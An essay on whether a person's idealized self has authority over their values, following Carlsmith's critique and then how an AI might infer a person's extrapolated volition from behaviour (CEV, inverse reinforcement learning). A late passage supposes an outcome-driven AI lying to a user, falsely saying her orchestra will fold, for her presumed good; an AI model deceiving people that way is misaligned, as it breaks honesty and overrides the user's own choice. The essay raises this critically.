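To idealize Ana's wants, someone must decide whether Ana-Plus reads about the convent or lives in it, what she learns first, how calm she is, and which of Ana's conflicting wishes she keeps. These choices can change the verdict, so Ana could fairly ask who gets to make them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works through the possible answers in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). The idealizing version of subjectivism had been his best guess about value, and he explains in the essay why he came to doubt that a person's idealized attitudes could have much authority.

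### No list of values to hold fixed

Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a dedicated place in its software. Anyone who reads that line knows what Clippy values without watching it act. They could give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence and then check that the line was still there.

A rule that the idealization procedure must not change Ana's values would be little help, because nobody could check whether it had been followed. She has no finished set of values to compare with the result. Her beliefs, loyalties and habits of judgment are tangled together, and Carlsmith assumes that human minds have no separate place that holds their values. If Ana had a consistent list of values, an advisor would only have to work out how to satisfy it. Because she doesn't, the procedure has to make something consistent out of the tangle, and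 for a subjectivist the result *is* what's valuable for her.

A procedure could leave some of Ana's attitudes unchanged, as Noggle would leave those at the centre of her web, but that wouldn't resolve conflicts such as the one between her admiration for humility and her wish for applause.

Carlsmith's other examples show that people expect idealization to do more than correct false beliefs. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, unaware that it is an unconscious robot built by aliens. Telling him would correct a factual mistake. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. He would donate if he imagined those lives more vividly. Harriet has a sadistic wish to see a colleague suffer and wishes she didn't have it. Denny and Harriet may have no false beliefs, so calling the piano or the sadism a mistake means siding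 with one of their attitudes against another. Carlsmith suspects that idealization appeals to people partly because they confuse taking sides in this way with correcting a mistake like Alfred's.

### Galaxy Joe

Joe Carlsmith thinks that a fully informed version of himself would need a memory and intellect closer to a god's than a human's. He imagines this advisor with a brain the size of a galaxy and calls him galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something the actual Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but he doesn't think it is conscious. Suppose the actual Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies. He can see what is good about the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a terrible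 mistake.

Beth understood what Beth-Plus wanted from her, even though she didn't care. Joe doesn't understand what galaxy Joe wants, so he can't compare it with anything he cares about. He knows he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him, but he would also agree with anyone who brainwashed him.

A patient who doesn't understand a surgeon's reasoning can still find out whether the surgeon's other patients recovered. Joe has no comparable way to check galaxy Joe's record, because on the subjectivist view galaxy Joe's attitudes are what make the world of light valuable for Joe. So a defender can't simply reply that people often take expert advice they don't understand.

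Carlsmith also asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a godlike intellect that had once been that dog. Few people would think so, which suggests that having developed from a creature isn't enough to give an advisor authority over it. Humans may be different, since many want to understand more and revise their aims accordingly. But this wish might support only the first few steps towards galaxy Joe.

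### Insight or manipulation

In a more ordinary case, a novel reliably turns its readers into egoists. Joe, who considers himself an altruist, learns that it would convert him too. The book contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. He might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards he would call it a better vision of life. If his advisor has to know everything, that presumably includes what it is like to read the novel, and the advisor may then become an egoist.

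We can judge persuasion against an independent truth when there is one. For example, an orator who convinces people that two plus two is five has misled them. A subjectivist can't judge the novel this way, because subjectivism holds that a person's attitudes determine what is good for them. Similarly, if Enoch's watch determined the time, there would be no point in cleaning it to make it more accurate.

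Carlsmith considers a test that doesn't need an independent truth, which is to distrust any influence that would have worked regardless of its content. If an orator could have talked Joe into anything, Joe has reason to be wary. But people who are attached to their home towns would have become just as attached to other towns had they grown up there, and this hardly makes the attachment illegitimate. The test may also fail to catch the novel, which might persuade readers only because of its content.

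People seem to think that insight can bring out who someone was all along, but their judgments about when it does depend on their own values. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), a replication of two studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe, found that participants attributed changes for the better to a person's true self more than changes for the worse. Liberals were more likely to see the true self in a change towards liberal views, and conservatives in a change towards conservative ones. *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method* (2019) discusses the related problem that people's conceptions of their own true selves depend on what they value. An altruist and an egoist could therefore sincerely disagree about whether the novel had revealed Joe or corrupted him. These findings don't show that nobody has a true self, but anyone who uses the true self to settle such disagreements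 needs a way to identify it that doesn't depend on the observer's values.

In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith still thinks that philosophers poorly understand the boundary between manipulation and legitimate influence, apart from obvious cases such as direct brainwashing. Asking the person may not help. He imagines a very capable AI that tries to avoid manipulating someone but can predict that their answer would depend on how it framed the question. Ana-Plus would presumably have the same problem if she knew Ana's psychology completely.

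### Fixing the procedure by the facts

Requiring full information and nothing else is one way to idealize a person without letting anybody choose how. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling candidate. Someone who knows everything has no reason to hesitate in case they learn something new, so what they do next is up to them.

Subjectivists often follow Hume in thinking that facts can't determine what anyone should want for its own sake. Carlsmith points out that if the facts we have now can't do this, having all of them won't help. Harriet could know everything about her colleague and the origins of her sadism and still be torn. The same person could develop into many different fully informed advisors.

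Which idealized version of a person develops may depend on the order in which the person learned things. In ordinary life the order often matters. In Carlsmith's example, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Without meeting her, he might still have read Seneca eventually, but with different friends and a different outlook.

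Experiments with professional philosophers suggest that training doesn't remove such effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. In one pair of cases, someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by switching it onto a track where it will kill one person or by pushing one person into its path. Among philosophers who saw the switch case first, 54% rated the two actions as equivalent, and 62% later endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, which says roughly that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Those who saw the push case first were more likely to rate the actions as equivalent and less likely to endorse the doctrine, so the order of the cases apparently also affected whether philosophers accepted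 a general principle.

A defender could say that Ana-Plus has far more time to think than a philosopher filling in a questionnaire. That might help, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects. Ana-Plus would also know about order effects and could try to correct for them. But even if she knew that she would have favoured the orchestra had she learned things in a different order, she still wouldn't know which order distorted her judgment.

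The advisor could be given a method of reasoning as well as full information. Many philosophers use reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Someone still has to decide how much a simple principle counts against a strong intuition. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that we copy the balance that works in subjects with right and wrong answers, such as physics and mathematics. He replies that simplicity may be a virtue in science because the truth is often simple, which is no reason to prefer simple values if there is no truth about them. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter raises a similar doubt about a proposal for making AIs good at philosophy, and quotes the proposal's defence that it gets "about as close as we can get" to the right answers. A subjectivist can't use that defence here, since for them the method is supposed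 to be what makes the answers right.

The same difficulty arises when philosophers make the advisor calm, empathetic or vividly imaginative, as they often do. The facts don't explain why a person's calm judgments should count for more than their heated ones, so whoever adds these traits is making a value judgment about what a good advisor is like.

### Letting the actual person choose

Ana seems the obvious person to make that judgment. Yudkowsky's proposal already gives people some say in how they are idealized, since it appeals partly to what they would want if they were more the people they wished they were. Harriet wishes she weren't sadistic, so her advisor wouldn't be sadistic. An advisor built to Ana's specification would also have a better claim to speak for her than one built to a philosopher's.

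But Ana may disagree with herself about the specification. On the day she visits the convent, she might want an advisor who is open to religious experience, and the next morning a sceptical one. Carlsmith compares using an ideal procedure to settle this with telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it using the best rule. He also questions the hope that Ana already has an implicit plan for working out her values, which an advisor only needs to carry out. The procedure someone would set up might depend on the weather, their breakfast or what they had been reading, and so might their view about which of these occasions best represented their plan.

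It's also unclear why Ana's wishes about the procedure should outrank her other wishes. Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadism is also just a wish. Most people would favor it, but probably because sadism is bad. Suppose someone pities a rival and wishes he were ruthless. If wishes about wishes always outrank others, his advisor should have no pity.

Carlsmith also worries that this approach would make Ana's views about idealization infallible. She would use them to judge everything else she cares about, and nothing could count against them. People don't usually treat their methods this way. If a kind of reflection that Ana trusted implied that she should give up music, she might reasonably conclude that something was wrong with the reflection. Other people might choose procedures that keep them ignorant. The woman who believes she exists to serve her family might want an advisor who never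 questions that belief. Rejecting her choice because she wouldn't make it if she were better informed would hand the choice to her idealized self.

### Letting the idealized person choose

If the right procedure is the one Ana-Plus would choose, we need to know who Ana-Plus is before we can find out how to construct her. One way out is to require only that someone who has gone through the procedure endorses having done so. Carlsmith thinks this is far too easy to satisfy. The novel's converts are glad they read it, and someone who brainwashed Ana into caring only about paperclips could also make her regard the process as enlightenment.

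A Swedish experiment shows how readily people can defend attitudes that someone has secretly given them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of some statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had strongly opposed government surveillance of email, for example, now seemed to support it. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain their answers, including two that had been reversed. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice the changes.

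The trick lasted only a few minutes and reversed single answers, not a person's whole outlook. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, also found signs that the original attitudes survive. Participants in Argentina were less confident in their altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change, and their voting intentions didn't shift. So a careful procedure might detect some kinds of tampering, but not just by asking people whether they agree with the result and why.

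Carlsmith also tries combining the person's present attitudes with repeated checks. For example, ten copies of him might think for a thousand years, taking each step of reasoning only if ten more copies endorsed it after thinking about it for another thousand years. He then wonders why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers. Someone who only wanted good advice could stop when more checking seemed pointless, but stopping is harder to justify if the output is supposed to determine what is valuable, because a longer procedure might have found a mistake in a shorter one.

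A commenter on the essay suggests moving in small steps. Ana might first get some sleep and a year without money worries, then decide what to change next. She has good reason to trust a rested version of herself more than an exhausted one, and probably to let that version choose the next step. But the commenter expects this approach to become less useful once the obvious problems are gone, and thinks that even simple changes could alter the balance between a person's conflicting desires. A year of rest might make the convent look attractive only because Ana had got used to the quiet.

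### Whether different procedures would agree

None of this would matter much if every sensible procedure led to the same advice, which Carlsmith allows might happen. But in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), he calls the idea that different people would reliably converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Convergence seems more likely among versions of Ana, because they start from the same psychology. But human minds are messy, so small differences in how someone resolves their inner conflicts could have large effects, and the convent and the orchestra would push her in different directions.

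Agreement might not be enough either. Carlsmith imagines an idea so seductive that every version of Joe is won over by it on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. They would all agree, much as everyone who reads the novel agrees, but we would still need a way to tell whether they agreed because of insight or manipulation.

A more modest reply is to accept that some questions have no determinate answer. Very few plausible versions of Joe would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he has good reason to think that doing so would be a mistake for him, even if his possible selves disagree about galaxy Joe's machines. He may also have good reason to prefer the world that any of them would create to the one he would create now without further thought. This reply preserves much ordinary advice but, like the partial ranking of Ana's lives, it may not settle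 whether she should choose the convent or the orchestra.

Gloor (2022), in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, explains when such gaps are harmless. He calls a person's values under-defined if even complete knowledge of their beliefs and psychology would not single out one set of values as theirs. This needn't bother someone whose decisions don't depend on the missing details, or someone who understands the gap and accepts it. It is a problem for people who would have reflected differently had they known about the gap. Ana, for example, might avoid forming any conviction about music because she assumes that enough reflection will reveal the right answer. If there is no right answer, she may lose her seat in the orchestra while she waits for one.

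Betting on convergence makes sense for Ana if she has no convictions to lose. If the procedures agree, she gains by deferring to them, and if they don't, she has no reason to prefer one result to another. Gloor argues that a similar bet on moral realism works only for people without such convictions. If the convent and the orchestra seem equally arbitrary to Ana, she loses little but time by reflecting more. But if she is already devoted to music, she is risking something she cares about, because an open-ended procedure could end that devotion merely because of the order in which she learned things.

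### Choosing which advisor to trust

Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless that person chooses to grant it. People can still make mistakes about how to get what they already value, as Alfred did. Beyond that, they can decide how far to defer to various advisors. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, even if every procedure he considers ideal would produce it. Carlsmith treats what the friend would become under certain conditions as one more fact for the friend to respond to.

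An idealized advisor can still be useful. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see what his actions really do to other people. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is, and if it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. If the ghost copied itself, altered its mind and founded a civilization, he would trust it less as it became harder to understand. Eventually, deciding whether to follow it would be more like creating his values than discovering them.

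He also argues that someone has to make a choice of this kind even under ideal conditions. Suppose a person should do whatever they would do with full information, and Ana-Plus, who has it, asks what to do. Under this theory, she should do whatever she would do in exactly her situation, which doesn't help her if she is still deciding. Carlsmith notes that a theory can avoid this loop if it relies on attitudes that people don't have to decide on, such as desires. Railton's does, since Ana-Plus may simply find that she wants Ana to enter the order. So the argument is stronger against theories based on judgments or choices than against Railton's.

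Gloor adds that setting up a procedure for reflection takes many judgment calls, such as whether to reflect alone or with friends and whether to alter one's capacity for emotion. A person who can make those decisions can arguably also form some convictions about what to value, since they have more experience with ordinary moral questions than with designing simulated lives. He thinks people partly discover their values and partly create them.

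An objector could say that Carlsmith has brought back the infallibility he complained about. He calls the creative choice "in a sense" infallible because it doesn't try to match any standard. But as he acknowledged in reply to a comment, choosing between the puppies and the world of light feels like something one could get badly wrong. He admits he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, except that people usually aren't indifferent when they make it.

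The objection is more serious for the woman who believes she exists to serve her family. She may hear an advisor say that her talents matter and sincerely decide to ignore the advice. If her service frustrates something else she values, Carlsmith can call her decision a mistake. If it doesn't, he can dislike what her upbringing did to her, but he can't say she is wrong about her own good. Many people will think she is wrong, and philosophers proposed ideal advisors partly to explain how someone like her could be. Carlsmith could reply that if someone else chose how she is idealized, that person's authority would only replace her family's.

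Another commenter on the essay doubts that anyone can stand apart from their possible selves and choose among them. Ana's upbringing and the books she happened to read first will influence which advisors appeal to her. Carlsmith replies that he didn't mean to solve the problem of divergence, and that taking responsibility for the decision still differs from assuming that some advisor already defines the right answer. Ana might accept this and choose the convent, knowing that she would have trusted a different advisor if she had visited the orchestra first.

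## How an AI would construct the advisor from a person's behaviour

Anyone who builds an AI to act on Ana's behalf has to write down a procedure for deciding which advisor to trust. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) sketches one for humanity as a whole. It proposes that a very powerful AI should start by working out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The AI would probably first have to work out what each individual would want, which is that person's extrapolated volition.

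### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, and thinks that giving him box A wouldn't help him. This conclusion requires little theory, because Fred would ask for box B as soon as he saw inside the boxes.

Most extrapolations would be harder to explain to the person as they are now, a difficulty Yudkowsky calls *distance*. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible, as Carlsmith found galaxy Joe's wishes. Yudkowsky also uses *spread* for how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and *muddle* for how much it contradicts itself. For example, a person's wish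 is muddled if they won't want a banana when they get one but will complain if they don't get one.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Suppose an AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up this reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow hatred altogether. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Most people would agree, but the AI could not have reached this conclusion from Fred's behaviour alone, because Fred gave a public-spirited reason. It also needed a rule for putting Fred's principles ahead of his hatred. A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, acknowledges that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others.

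Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. He doesn't hold an AI to the same limit, so it matters a lot how the AI would infer what Fred would want from what Fred does.

### From a predictive model to advice

In 2004 Yudkowsky called the procedure a "dynamic" and described its central part only as "something complicated". He noted that the name guarantees nothing, since one could give it to a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets its waving leaves. In a later comment on crazy88's post, he outlined four steps: the AI builds a model that predicts how the person decides, separates their basic values from their beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. The model first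 predicts that the person about to drink bleach will drink it, but predicts that they will refuse once the AI has replaced their belief that the glass holds water.

An AI would build the predictive model mostly from data. It could learn from Ana's emails and practice log that she practises more before auditions and leaves the prioress's letters unanswered for weeks. Yudkowsky considers this step straightforward in principle, in the sense that perfect chess is for a machine with unlimited computing power. The builder still has to decide how the model should generalize to situations Ana has never faced, such as life under vows. No existing personalized model can predict a person perfectly, but suppose this one could.

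Separating Ana's values from her beliefs is harder. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey work in economics and machine learning that tries to infer preferences from choices. They explain that many combinations of preferences and beliefs produce the same behaviour, so researchers have to add assumptions. One group inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve by assuming that the players wanted to win. But Ana's goal is what the AI is trying to find out. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. That would be self-defeating here, because if Ana's beliefs were already accurate, replacing them would change nothing.

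Suppose that playing in the orchestra is worth 5 to Ana, that she keeps playing, and that the AI estimates an 80% chance that she would be content in the order. These numbers are invented. Three accounts of her values and beliefs fit her behaviour equally well.

| What Ana values about the order | Her estimate of her chance of contentment | Value of entering on her beliefs | Value of entering on the AI's beliefs |
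|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment there, worth 10 | 30% | 3 | 8 |
| Contentment there, worth 4 | 75% | 3 | 3.2 |
| Taking the vow, worth 3 whatever follows | 30% | 3 | 3 |

On all three accounts, Ana values entering the order at 3 and therefore prefers music. After the swap, the AI would recommend the order on the account where she values contentment there at 10, and music on the other two. Learning that Ana puts her chances of contentment at 30% would rule out only the account on which she puts them at 75%.

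Rawat and Rust give the general form of this problem. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward a person gets from action *a* in situation *s*, let *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) be the probability they assign to ending up in situation *s*′, and let *β* be the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. For any function *h* that assigns a number to each situation, the reward

*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* Σ *h*(*s*′)*p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) − *h*(*s*)

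leads to exactly the same behaviour as *r*. It pays the person in advance for where an action is likely to lead and takes the payment back when they leave that situation. Given the person's own beliefs, the additions cancel out on average. In the table, setting *h* to 10 for contentment and 0 for everything else, and ignoring discounting, turns a contentment worth 10 into a vow worth 3. But once the AI replaces *p* with its own probabilities, the additions no longer cancel, and the two rewards can recommend different choices.

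The swap also requires someone to decide what counts as a belief. Ana wants to enter the order partly because she believes that God hears prayer. If the AI treats this as a factual belief and considers it improbable, the swap removes much of her reason to go, and the AI has in effect made the choice for her based on its own view of religion. If it treats her faith as one of her values, the swap leaves her faith in place. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and that his wish to be free of hatred would grow even after he learned that such beings are a myth. Ana's devotion might or might not survive in a similar way, as a love of silence and communal life.

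The builder has to decide what happens when the model is run again. In crazy88's post, Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish an *idealized* version of a person from an *extrapolated* one. An idealized Ana would have certain perfections, perhaps unlimited speed of thought, however she came to have them, while an extrapolated Ana is whoever Ana would become through specified changes, and need not be ideal. The idealized version might see every consequence of the AI's information at once, while the extrapolated one might spend years absorbing it and come to value different things along the way. Yudkowsky suspects neither notion is enough. An accurate model of a human being would be very messy, and he thinks getting coherent advice from it takes more than changing one part and running it forward.

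### Many goals behind the same behaviour

The AI could learn more by asking Ana whether she would still take the vow if she knew she would be miserable. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant, and asking about imagined cases might help in a similar way. But these methods assume that Ana pursues her goals well, or at least that the AI knows how she falls short.

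Suppose Ana has told the religious order three times that she will join in the spring, and each time has found a reason to wait. Her grandmother, who raised her, prays every day that she will join. Perhaps Ana wants to join but is afraid of making a promise she can't take back. Or perhaps she wants to play music and professes piety out of loyalty to her grandmother. Both explanations predict the postponements, her warm letters to the prioress and her hours of practice.

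Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the problem with a short equation:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

Here *R* is the person's reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The letter *p* now stands for a *planner*, everything that turns those wants into action, including skill, fear and bias. The policy *π* lists what the person does in every situation. The AI can observe *π* but has to infer *p* and *R*. On one reading, *R* ranks the order first and *p* leads the person to put off irrevocable commitments. On the other, *R* ranks music first and *p* leads the person to tell a grandmother what she hopes to hear.

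With full information, the two readings lead to opposite advice. Suppose the AI learns that the orchestra is solvent, Ana's tendons are sound and most sisters like her stay. If she is afraid, her advisor will probably tell her to enter the order and will help her manage the fear. If she is being loyal, her advisor will tell her to take the orchestra seat and talk to her grandmother. The AI can't tell which advisor is hers just by replacing her beliefs about the orchestra and the order.

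Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner produces *π* when given that reward function. Their proof defines a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces *π*. They assume the AI already knows the whole policy, so watching Ana for another ten years wouldn't help it identify her reward function.

When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them, and argue that this doesn't single out the right pair. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest. For example, Ana might have no goals and just act as she does, or her only goal at each moment might be to do what she is doing. Any pair that correctly predicts her behaviour contains enough information to produce *π*, and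 turning *π* into one of these absurd pairs takes very little extra code. A sensible account of Ana is longer because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

They also show that the opposite reward is about as simple as the right one. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*, and the two added minus signs hardly lengthen the program. If Ana is fairly good at pursuing her goals, her behaviour fits equally well with her having the opposite goals and being reliably bad at pursuing them.

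These simplicity results are less secure than the proof that a planner always exists. They depend on which programming languages count as reasonable, and the claim that sensible accounts are more complex is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. Nobody would take seriously the idea that Ana wants the reverse of everything, but Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to assumptions people share about what others probably want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. The shared assumptions may not settle whether Ana is afraid, as her grandmother would say, or loyal, as her viola teacher would say, because both readings are sensible.

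Ana's own opinion is important evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the order of questions affects how people report their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. They add that the way someone divides behaviour into goals and errors reflects that person's culture and personality. An AI's conclusion that Ana was afraid might therefore depend as much on its builder's assumptions as on Ana.

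### Ways around the problem

Researchers have since tried several ways to supply the missing assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) specifies in advance how limited attention distorts choices, then estimates the strength of the distortion from behaviour, including in driving scenarios. One could similarly specify how fear delays commitments and estimate how fearful Ana is. This would help if the specification were right, but if Ana wasn't afraid at all, the AI would have trouble finding that out.

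Skalse and Abate studied methods that infer a reward from behaviour under standard assumptions about how people choose. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that a very slight error in those assumptions can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the most common assumptions, and which departures from them lead to faulty conclusions. A builder could use these results to tell when an inference about Ana is safe, but only if they know something about how her behaviour departs from the standard models.

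*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning from tasks where the goal is already known. Everyone agrees that Ana wanted to pass her driving test, for example, so if she kept postponing that too, it becomes more plausible that she is postponing the convent out of fear. This method assumes that someone has labelled Ana's goals correctly in the easy cases and that she handles a vocation much as she handled the driving test. Observing the convent case can't establish either assumption.

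The AI could also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. Suppose 80% of Ana's rehearsals go well, but she registers only half of the good ones as good. She would then make each choice with exactly the same probability as an unbiased musician whose rehearsals go well 40% of the time and whose other options are adjusted in the same way. The paper proves that someone who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two they are watching.

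They also prove that intervening can expose confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. If an observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who was confident enough at first probably keeps choosing it. The method doesn't work for every bias. Arranging bad rehearsals wouldn't reveal that Ana overlooks half of the good ones, because she and the unbiased musician would both notice every bad one. Whether observation alone can reveal confirmation bias is an open question.

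Ana's friends could try a gentler test and persuade the order to offer her a trial year with no vows. If she fears permanence, she would probably accept, and if she only claims to be pious, she would probably find another excuse. Her response would be good evidence, and probably enough for most friends. But the test relies on the friends having already narrowed the explanations to two and assumed how Ana would act under each. She might instead accept for her grandmother's sake.

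An AI trained on a large amount of human writing would have learned many assumptions of this kind. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models already have the common sense that earlier safety researchers expected to be hard to specify. Such a model is very unlikely to conclude that Ana wants the reverse of everything. But its assumptions come from how people in general interpret one another, and people would disagree about Ana.

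### What the estimate is an estimate of

Muehlhauser and Williamson defended their parliament by saying that an AI needs only a useful estimate of a person's good, not a definition that has to give a plausible answer in every case. This is a good defence when it is clear what the AI has to estimate. Fred wants the diamond, and an AI that is 95% sure it is in box B can help him without a theory of well-being.

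For Ana it is much less clear what the AI is estimating. It might be estimating facts about her that exist whether or not anyone idealizes her, as Railton would say. The estimate could then be wrong, and better methods could improve it, but the AI wouldn't need to build a version of Ana. It could study her as a doctor would. Or it might be estimating what a fully informed Ana would want. If her fully informed selves disagree, or if her preference depends on the order in which she learned things, there is no single answer to approximate, and more computing power wouldn't help.

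Yudkowsky's comment on the post fits poorly with the defence. He compares the AI's task to chess, where a programmer can start approximating good moves only after specifying what a perfect move would be. In his 2004 essay he says he can only take the reply he would give if he knew more and thought faster, and "call it the right answer". Arbital goes further and identifies what is right, for a given speaker at a given time, with the speaker's extrapolated volition. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky also writes that humanity's collective volition "is not an external thing" that an independent AI tries to satisfy. These passages make the extrapolation look much more like a definition than a measurement.

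A defender could reply that people were able to estimate temperature long before anyone could define it properly, because different thermometers roughly agreed. If many different methods of extrapolating Ana gave the same advice, the AI would have some reason to trust it, even without knowing exactly what they were measuring. But the methods would need to differ in their assumptions about her planner, since methods that all assume she is afraid would agree for that reason alone.

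Yudkowsky also argues that the programmers don't have to get the procedure exactly right, because the AI can use a satisfactory version to work out what procedure people would prefer, and then switch to that one. But he recognizes that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each of which would select itself if used to choose again. If the AI's first model of Ana treats her hesitation as fear, the extrapolated Ana may well want a procedure that discounts fear. An approximately right start is reassuring only if the later steps shrink its errors, and Skalse and Abate's results suggest that small errors in interpreting behaviour can become large errors about goals.

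The defence is strongest when the AI uses its estimate cautiously. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of an extrapolated person and keep options open elsewhere. In the 2004 essay, he wants an early version of the AI to call a programmer or shut down safely when spread and muddle are too great. He would also trust distant extrapolations more as warnings than as instructions. If people's far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now understands, the AI would have good reason not to destroy existing cheesecake but little reason to fill everyone's life with it. Similarly, nearly any extrapolated Ana would want a warning about poison in the convent's well, whichever life she preferred.

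Whether the AI recognizes that it should be cautious depends on the assumptions it starts with. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of a person's behaviour, given their goals, as

*P*(*π*|*R*) = Σ *P*(*π*|*R*, *p*)*P*(*p*)

where the sum runs over all possible planners. Without *P*(*p*), a prior probability for each planner, it has no value. Since the fear and loyalty readings predict Ana's behaviour equally well, observing her leaves their relative probability unchanged. If the builder starts the AI at 90% for fear and 10% for loyalty, it will still be at 90% after years of observation, and may see little reason to hesitate. A builder who starts at 50% for each will get an AI that treats the matter as open. Even then, keeping Ana's options open may be impossible, since the orchestra won't hold her seat forever.

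### Fixed constraints, and doing without a hidden goal

Some critics would limit what an AI may do even if it could extrapolate people's wishes perfectly. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that AI should pursue competence within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They object that Yudkowsky's proposal is "volitional all the way down", because its only test of what is correct is still what people would want. An AI following that proposal would deceive people if it concluded that their idealized selves would endorse a kindly deception, whereas Kazeev and Phan's constraints would forbid it.

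An AI that cares about outcomes has a reason to deceive people, because it will discover that false confidence can help them stick to a treatment or train for a marathon. In Ana's case, an AI that was sure she was only afraid might falsely tell her that the orchestra was about to fold, and its extrapolated Ana might even be grateful afterwards. A ban on such lies protects her whether or not the AI has understood her. The ban limits what the AI may do for Ana and need not reflect her wishes, much as a lawyer may refuse to lie for a client who wants them to.

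But an AI can't tell from the constraints what Ana wants. It could honestly and lawfully encourage her to enter the order or to join the orchestra. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as competent help, and that once the fixed minimum is met, choosing between contested goals is a legitimate value tradeoff. That is a reasonable rule for AI systems in general, but the AI still has to know Ana's goal or have her choose one. Their accuracy requirement also offers little guidance on whether to replace her belief that God hears prayer, because there is no benchmark to check that belief against.

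Leibo and colleagues, who are writing mainly about societies, reject the search for a hidden goal altogether. They regard coherent extrapolated volition as perhaps the purest expression of the idea that humanity has such a goal for an AI to discover. In their view, it implies that moral disagreements ultimately come from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They think people can disagree fundamentally and still live together, because norms and institutions help them manage their conflicts. Their criticism is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who wants the AI to act only where extrapolated wishes agree and doesn't assume that they all will. But he does think it is worth looking for that agreement first, while Leibo and colleagues would rather study how people live together without it.

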